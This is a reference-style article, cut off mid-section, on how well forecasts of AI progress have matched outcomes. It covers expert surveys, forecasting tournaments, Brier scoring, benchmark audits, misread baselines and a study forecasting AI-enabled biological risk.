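# Why Forecasts of AI Progress Miss Important Developments

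## Kinds of AI forecast and the ways they can miss

An AI forecast is a claim about how artificial intelligence will develop or what will follow from it. Many forecasts are about a number that will be published by a known date, such as a company's revenue or the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems). Others are about the year when machines will match people at every kind of work. Enough forecasts have come due to allow a forecast audit, which compares forecasts recorded in advance with what happened. Accuracy on one quantity has not carried over to others. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to the group's survey for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

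### The main kinds of forecast

An expert survey pools many researchers' answers to the same questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled answer was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the researchers could not explain the gap. The answers also depended on the question's format. People who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, while people who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The organisers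 repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the two dates had moved to 2042 and 2098.

Forecasting tournaments and panels deal mostly in narrower questions, many of which resolve soon enough for the organisers to score the answers. The participants are often a mix of domain experts and superforecasters, who have proven records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* concerned the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year the median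 expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The choice of panel members can affect the forecasts considerably. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, contrasts his own group, fairly bullish on transformative change from AI, with the more bearish forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament.

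Trend extrapolation means assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that METR's horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about eleven hours in two years. If it doubled every four months, it would grow to 64 hours, so the forecast depends heavily on which part of the curve the forecaster extends.

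Some models forecast AI progress from computing power. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which uses estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to project when AI developers will have comparable resources. Her median date for human-level AI was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that with newer trend data, the central estimates are around 2030. They also point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has demonstrated that matching the brain's computation would make an AI as capable as a person.

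A written scenario is a story with dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, with each period following from the last. Readers can see technology, money and politics side by side and ask whether they fit together, which a list of separate probabilities does not allow. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, have only an 11% chance of all coming true.

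### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will reach a certain benchmark score by December, a 30% chance that a parliament will pass an AI law, and a 60% chance that a company's revenue will double. The model reaches the score, the law fails, and revenue does not double. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the Brier score is about 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

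Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it vanishes when p = q. The second term reflects her uncertainty about the event and is small for rare events, which makes scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a low Brier score, 0.07, for experts who forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead. But if such variables seldom change, someone who predicted "no change" every time might have done about as well.

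A forecaster who habitually expects little change can have an excellent record right up to the event that matters. In the essay's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. If it first strikes in the fiftieth year, a forecaster who says 2% every year will have a worse record for the first 49 years than one who says 0%. Over the full fifty years, their Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0200 respectively, so the forecaster who ruled out the catastrophe trails by only 0.0004.

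Many AI questions call for a quantity or a date rather than a yes or no, and forecasters usually answer these with a median. One person's median is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A group's median is the middle answer. The AI Futures Project combines the two by taking the median of individual medians. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Their result, 2047, is therefore the midpoint of an averaged curve and may not be the middle respondent's date. A median can also differ from the most likely value. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work), but its team's medians were somewhat later.

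Half of all outcomes should land above a forecaster's median, so one that does is not in itself an error. Repeated outcomes on the same side of the median are evidence of error, but ten benchmark scores that rise together are weaker evidence than ten independent surprises.

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. Calibration does not require much insight. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Sarma and colleagues write that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a strong record of calibration on its resolved questions, but that success on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about events without precedent. Calibration also can't be checked for developments that no one wrote a question about.

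### Three ways to miss

It helps to separate three ways in which a forecast can miss. The division is this reference's own, not a standard one.

A forecaster may predict the wrong value for a measured quantity. Superforecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July of that year (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

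A forecaster may predict a quantity correctly but wrongly infer its effects. For example, someone in the early days of factory electrification might have foreseen how fast it would spread but expected productivity to jump at once. That expectation would have been two to four decades early, based on the lag that Sarma and colleagues give for American manufacturing.

Forecasts can also miss a development because nobody asked about it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that in AI the correct hypothesis is often missing from the list forecasters consider, and its main example is the rise of large language models.

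The same event can be a different kind of miss for different forecasters. A panel that was asked about AI revenue and didn't predict the boom of 2026 got a value wrong. Somebody who forecast benchmark scores correctly but assumed that customers would be slow to pay made a wrong inference, and somebody who never thought about revenue left the boom out entirely. The distinction matters because scoring detects only some of these misses. A Brier score reflects wrong values, but wrong inferences can be detected only if the same people answered questions about both the quantity and its effects. A question that nobody asked has no effect on a forecaster's score.

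Hindsight bias can make any surprise look like something forecasters should have seen. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overrate how predictable it was and to remember their earlier expectations as closer to it than they were. Forecasts with a date on them guard against the faulty memory, but they do not show what a sensible person could have foreseen. A missed development therefore counts as a blind spot only if someone named it at the time, or if the facts then available were enough for a careful person to ask about it. Without that condition, every surprise would be a blind spot, and it would make no sense to ask which methods find more of them.

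The condition is still a bit too easy to meet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the idea of superforecasters, has pointed out that when many people make many forecasts, a few lucky hits are inevitable. So an early warning is better evidence if it came with reasons that turned out to be right.

### Early errors in both directions

The first decades of AI research offer a test of that rule. People had told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that AI had been hyped repeatedly, and that today's forecasts must therefore be too optimistic as well. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources to check whether the record supported this.

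By one estimate, hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "explosion" of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Part of the optimism rested on a wrong inference. Several early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought, but computers mastered chess without gaining general intelligence.

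But Muehlhauser also found that later accounts exaggerate the best-known quotations. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years, while 42% chose the most distant option, more than 50 years. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks, and researchers themselves coined "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling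 them.

The early optimism was probably a blind spot, since several people pointed out the difficulty at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually hard for the computers of the day and might need a different type of machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, to which AI researchers hardly replied. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study at the time, he might well have shared the optimism, and that with more than 40 he would likely have ended up closer to Shannon. He also admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

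Sceptics were wrong too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, while granting that programs that learned to play checkers already existed. Shannon wrote in 1963 that prophecies are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. He added that people predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

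Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from the pattern of these old predictions. The most commonly cited collection contains 65 individual forecasts, and 46 of them come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for an institute with ties to the futurists assembled the list, and searching other networks might have produced quite different forecasts. The collection is therefore weak evidence for a rule such as "discount whatever AI researchers expect".

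A recent case gives another reason to be wary of that rule. According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years. If it holds up, the survey's median was about 28 years too late, and correcting it for past hype would have made it even later.

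## What audits of resolved forecasts found

Several groups have checked large sets of AI forecasts against what happened. The forecasts in the oldest sets were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. In sets from 2022 onwards, AI systems have mostly scored higher on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, although the forecasts in one survey of AI enthusiasts were close to the actual scores.

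### Early sets of forecasts

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school essay and winning at *Angry Birds*. For each milestone, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it had happened. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with the state of AI in February 2023. He judged that 10 milestones had happened, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21.

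Levermore also checked whether the experts would have scored better if they had been more cautious or bolder. If they had thought every milestone was 1.5 times further away, their score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures). If they had thought every milestone was 1.5 times closer, it would have worsened to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 also made the score worse. Discounting all the forecasts for hype would therefore have made them less accurate.

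The score is less impressive than it looks, though. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones but had no idea which ones could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. So the experts got the overall pace about right, but their score is hardly evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. AI advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore also rounded their probabilities down, which made their score slightly worse.

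In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander went through the same milestones and counted six that the experts had predicted too early and six too late. Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly different respondents. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

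Some of those misses are odd because Grace had kept milestones in the survey that AI had already reached. A poker program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet respondents did not expect a machine good enough to win the World Series until 2027. But ChatGPT reached five other milestones three months after the survey ended, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

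Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. The two surveys were six years apart, and the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years, half the shift expected if people always gave the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 panel's accuracy was partly due to when Grace happened to survey them.

Metaculus provides a larger set of resolved forecasts, covering more kinds of question. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the platform, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. An analyst tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell within the range that forecasters had thought possible. If forecasts have no bias, each tenth of the forecast probability should contain a tenth of the outcomes. The 69 outcomes showed no significant departure from that pattern.

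The forecasts had appeared unbiased overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When the analyst separated the questions by subject, benchmark scores had come in above the forecasts, while computing power and the number of research papers had come in below. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, also fell slightly short, but chance could explain the gap.

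The analyst was wary of concluding that AI improves faster than people expect on tests and more slowly in its effects on the world. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and do little for AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

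Accuracy was also poor. On a scale where spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with the outcome more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their forecast distribution than between there and the median.

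### Benchmark scores since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

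Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading-comprehension questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

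The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were further off. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes captured a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million.

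A different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. In its yearly forecasting survey, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

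Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. On FrontierMath they forecast 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Only 22 people answered the same question on Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, but their latest estimate was also close, at 42.4%. Some of them may have updated their forecasts late in the year.

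The survey's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and underestimated them on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. They forecast a best score of 62%, partly because many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, but the actual best score was 82%.

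Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the respondents' error. The RE-Bench result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have beaten it. Because finding a missing result can only raise a benchmark's best recorded score, an audit done soon after the deadline can make forecasters look a little less pessimistic than they were.

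Respondents to the survey also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangerous abilities, which it scored as low, medium, high or critical. They thought a rise more likely than not for cybersecurity and for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% probability to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that rating rose as well. OpenAI's definition of "high" included models that could help people with basic training create a known threat, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but a high rating did not require this.

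The three median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to support strong conclusions, and because OpenAI assigned the ratings, respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as its technology. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and puts new questions to its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

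Experts also expected slow progress on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 their median forecasts were scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The surprise was smaller than the percentages suggest. According to a comment under the institute's article, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems, and neither source explains the difference.

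LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 also soon looked low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that figure was already above the public's median forecast and not far below the medians for experts and superforecasters. As of late 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel, so the evidence on LEAP consists of individual questions like these.

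The table lists the main results, including one on research mathematics. Percentages marked "chance" are the probabilities forecasters gave to what happened; the other percentages are benchmark scores.

| Audit | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore, 2016 survey | Milestones reached by early 2023, out of 32 | About 9 | 10 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | MATH | Superforecasters 9.3% chance, experts 21.4% | Happened |
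| | MMLU | Superforecasters 7.2% chance, experts 25% | Happened |
| | QuALITY | Superforecasters 20.1% chance, experts 43.5% | Happened |
| | Olympiad gold medal | Superforecasters 2.3% chance, experts 8.6% | Happened, July 2025 |
| Epoch AI, survey for 2025 | RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
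| | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium | 60% chance | Happened |
| | OpenAI's autonomy rating rises to medium | 65% chance | Happened |
| | OpenAI's chemical, biological and nuclear rating rises to high | 30% chance | Happened |
| Murphy and colleagues, LEAP | FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
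| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Todd, December 2024 survey | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed September 2026, not formally validated |

### Research mathematics

Forecasters have been especially far off on mathematics. The median date by which they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for a top journal moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. The date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027. Alexander notes that most other dates moved later between the two surveys.

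OpenAI says it has solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before OpenAI's announcement. As of 24 October 2026, when Todd published his scoring, nobody had formally validated OpenAI's solution.

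LEAP's members had considered this kind of event about a year earlier. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025, including how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

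If the proof holds, the median expert will score well on that question, because a 60% forecast for something that happens has a squared error of 0.16. Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 would have a squared error of 0.86. But the expert's forecast covered 15 years, while Todd's covered little more than two, so her better score would not mean that she expected the result in 2026.

Todd says his estimate was low because he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A better benchmark forecast would have corrected the first error but not the second, which was a wrong inference. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic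 Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Even if reviewers found a fatal error in the proof, forecasters would still have underestimated AI's mathematical ability, because the olympiad result and the FrontierMath scores do not depend on the proof. Citing an article in *The Economist* about a claim by OpenAI, Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. But those solutions might not count towards the 2054 forecast, which was about problems as famous as the Millennium Prize Problems.

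### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The benchmark results seem to support him, but they are weaker evidence than their large number suggests.

If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Forecasters who see something that unlikely happen should conclude that their view of AI was badly wrong. But if one cause lay behind all four, so that any AI able to win olympiad gold would also do well on the other tests, the chance of all four would be just the chance of the olympiad result, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

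The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because a language model that improves tends to get better at many tests at once. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated across models. So the domain experts may have been only somewhat unlucky, but the superforecasters' result is still hard to explain by luck alone.

Few questions have resolved, and those that resolve early may be unrepresentative. LEAP's members forecast the FrontierMath score for 2030, and by 2026 the best score had already passed their median, so the median was too low. If it had been too high, that would not have been certain until the end of 2030. Early answers to long-range questions about records will therefore contain a higher share of underestimates than the full set. The 2025 survey does not have this problem because all its questions had the same deadline,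 and its benchmark forecasts missed in both directions, some too high and others too low.

Todd is also grading his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the AI companies' hype, so the finding that nearly everyone was too cautious suits him. But the scores he cites are public, and he reports his own bad misses. Of his five formal forecasts on the LEAP panel, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five is a small sample, and he says he made the forecasts quickly.

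Some forecasts were too high, such as the 2025 survey's forecast of public concern about AI. Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and so far they have been right. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. By that measure, *AI 2027* slightly overestimated progress.

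In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI systems at work inside the companies. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success in the company's own work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's figures implied. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail.

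Todd and Naam can both be right. METR's tasks have clear success conditions, and much research work does not, so a forecaster could underestimate progress on the benchmark and overestimate how much it would matter in a laboratory. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds another uneven record in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Its technical claims, including those about chatbots and agents, held up, but most of its political and cultural claims did not.

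A safer conclusion than Todd's would be that almost everyone underestimated benchmark scores, though even that has an exception in the 421 people who answered the 2025 survey.

### Which forecasters did better

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were less surprised by AI than superforecasters were. The experts had also expected more progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, but there the superforecasters were closer to the truth. The experts may have done better on AI because they expect more from technology in general, rather than because they knew the field. With so few questions, it is hard to tell.

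The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of the participants.

Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts on AI. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, reports that the two groups mostly agree, and that experts tend to expect more progress where they differ. But in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact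 on society about twice as much as the experts had, according to the institute.

A forecaster's profession seems to matter little. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected it later.

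How the organisers find their respondents may matter more. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most of LEAP's distinguished panel expected. The AI Digest's respondents were mostly junior enthusiasts, many of whom thought AI might be catastrophic, and their one-year forecast was already 40% for the end of 2025. The enthusiasts were right on this benchmark, but they also expected too much public concern about AI, so they shouldn't be trusted on everything.

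The leaders of AI companies are harder to judge because they usually give no probabilities and choose what to predict. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The median LEAP expert was much more cautious, expecting white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, while Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

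Optimists have a poor record on AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, of which only one, about an olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses include Musk's prediction for 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, and a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site's editors choose what they call the loudest public predictions, which are probably bolder than average. They also count a prediction as a miss whether it comes true a few months late or is decades off.

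Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He says that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Applied in proportion, this lenient rule would count a one-year prediction as correct if the event happened at any time in the next three years.

Nobody has yet scored experts, superforecasters and company leaders on the same set of AI questions. The 2022 tournament does allow a comparison between its participants and two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the rules, although assuming no change would have been useless for the AI benchmarks. Taking the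 median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the medians beat the trend rule.

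## Outdated starting points and misread trends

To extend a trend, forecasters need to know a quantity's current level and how fast it has been changing. They have been wrong about both, and an error in either skews a forecast before they make any judgement about the future.

### Old figures for the present

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave respondents a list of current scores to start from. For SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, the list gave 55%, the score of an Amazon coding agent. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had reached 71.7%. The organisers updated the list several weeks after the survey opened, and Epoch AI found that some respondents who explained their forecasts seemed to have reasoned from the lower figure. Someone who started there and expected a rise of 15 points would have forecast 70%, below o3's existing score.

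The outdated figure probably lowered the group's median. The median was still too high, at 88% against an actual 80.9%, so the outdated figure may have made the group more accurate.

An outdated starting figure made the survey's revenue forecasts less accurate. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI at the end of 2025, and gave $4.7 billion as the current figure. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

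Epoch AI attributes most of the error to extraordinary growth, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion. The old baseline may have contributed more than this explanation suggests. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the newer figure. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, which is a factor of 1.36 from the old baseline multiplied by 1.40 from the unexpected growth. If respondents did multiply the figure they were given, the two errors were about equally large.

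Respondents could have reduced their error by checking the date of the $4.7 billion figure. Tripling it over the twelve months of 2025 gives $14 billion, but growth at the same rate over the sixteen months from August 2024 gives about $20 billion.

Some of this lag is unavoidable, since AI companies know their results before anyone else does. One participant in a 2022 forecasting contest later said that he skipped a question because he knew the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. Published results also go out of date quickly. In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, forecast METR's time horizon at 50% success for the year, and by early March it judged the forecast clearly too conservative.

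### The biological-risk study

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the risk would change if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

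*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a paper by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most participants thought AI would not match a group of top-performing virologists on a virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 could already do so by April 2025.

It is uncertain whether any model had passed the threshold when the participants answered. The Forecasting Research Institute says that models reached some of the abilities in the months after the survey. But the participants could hardly have known how small the remaining gap was, because Williams and colleagues ran their comparison with the virologists only after seeing how important the experts considered it. When models pass a threshold within months that people had placed five or more years away, the more likely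 explanation is that those people misjudged what models could already do, since even slow progress soon closes a small gap.

The wrong date also affected the estimate of risk. If the median expert's two answers are taken at face value, the estimate for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%, because the condition for the higher figure had already been met. The experts thought precautions could help. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

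However, an expert who learns that a model has passed a test early may reasonably conclude that the test meant less than she had thought. A later trial gives this some support. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

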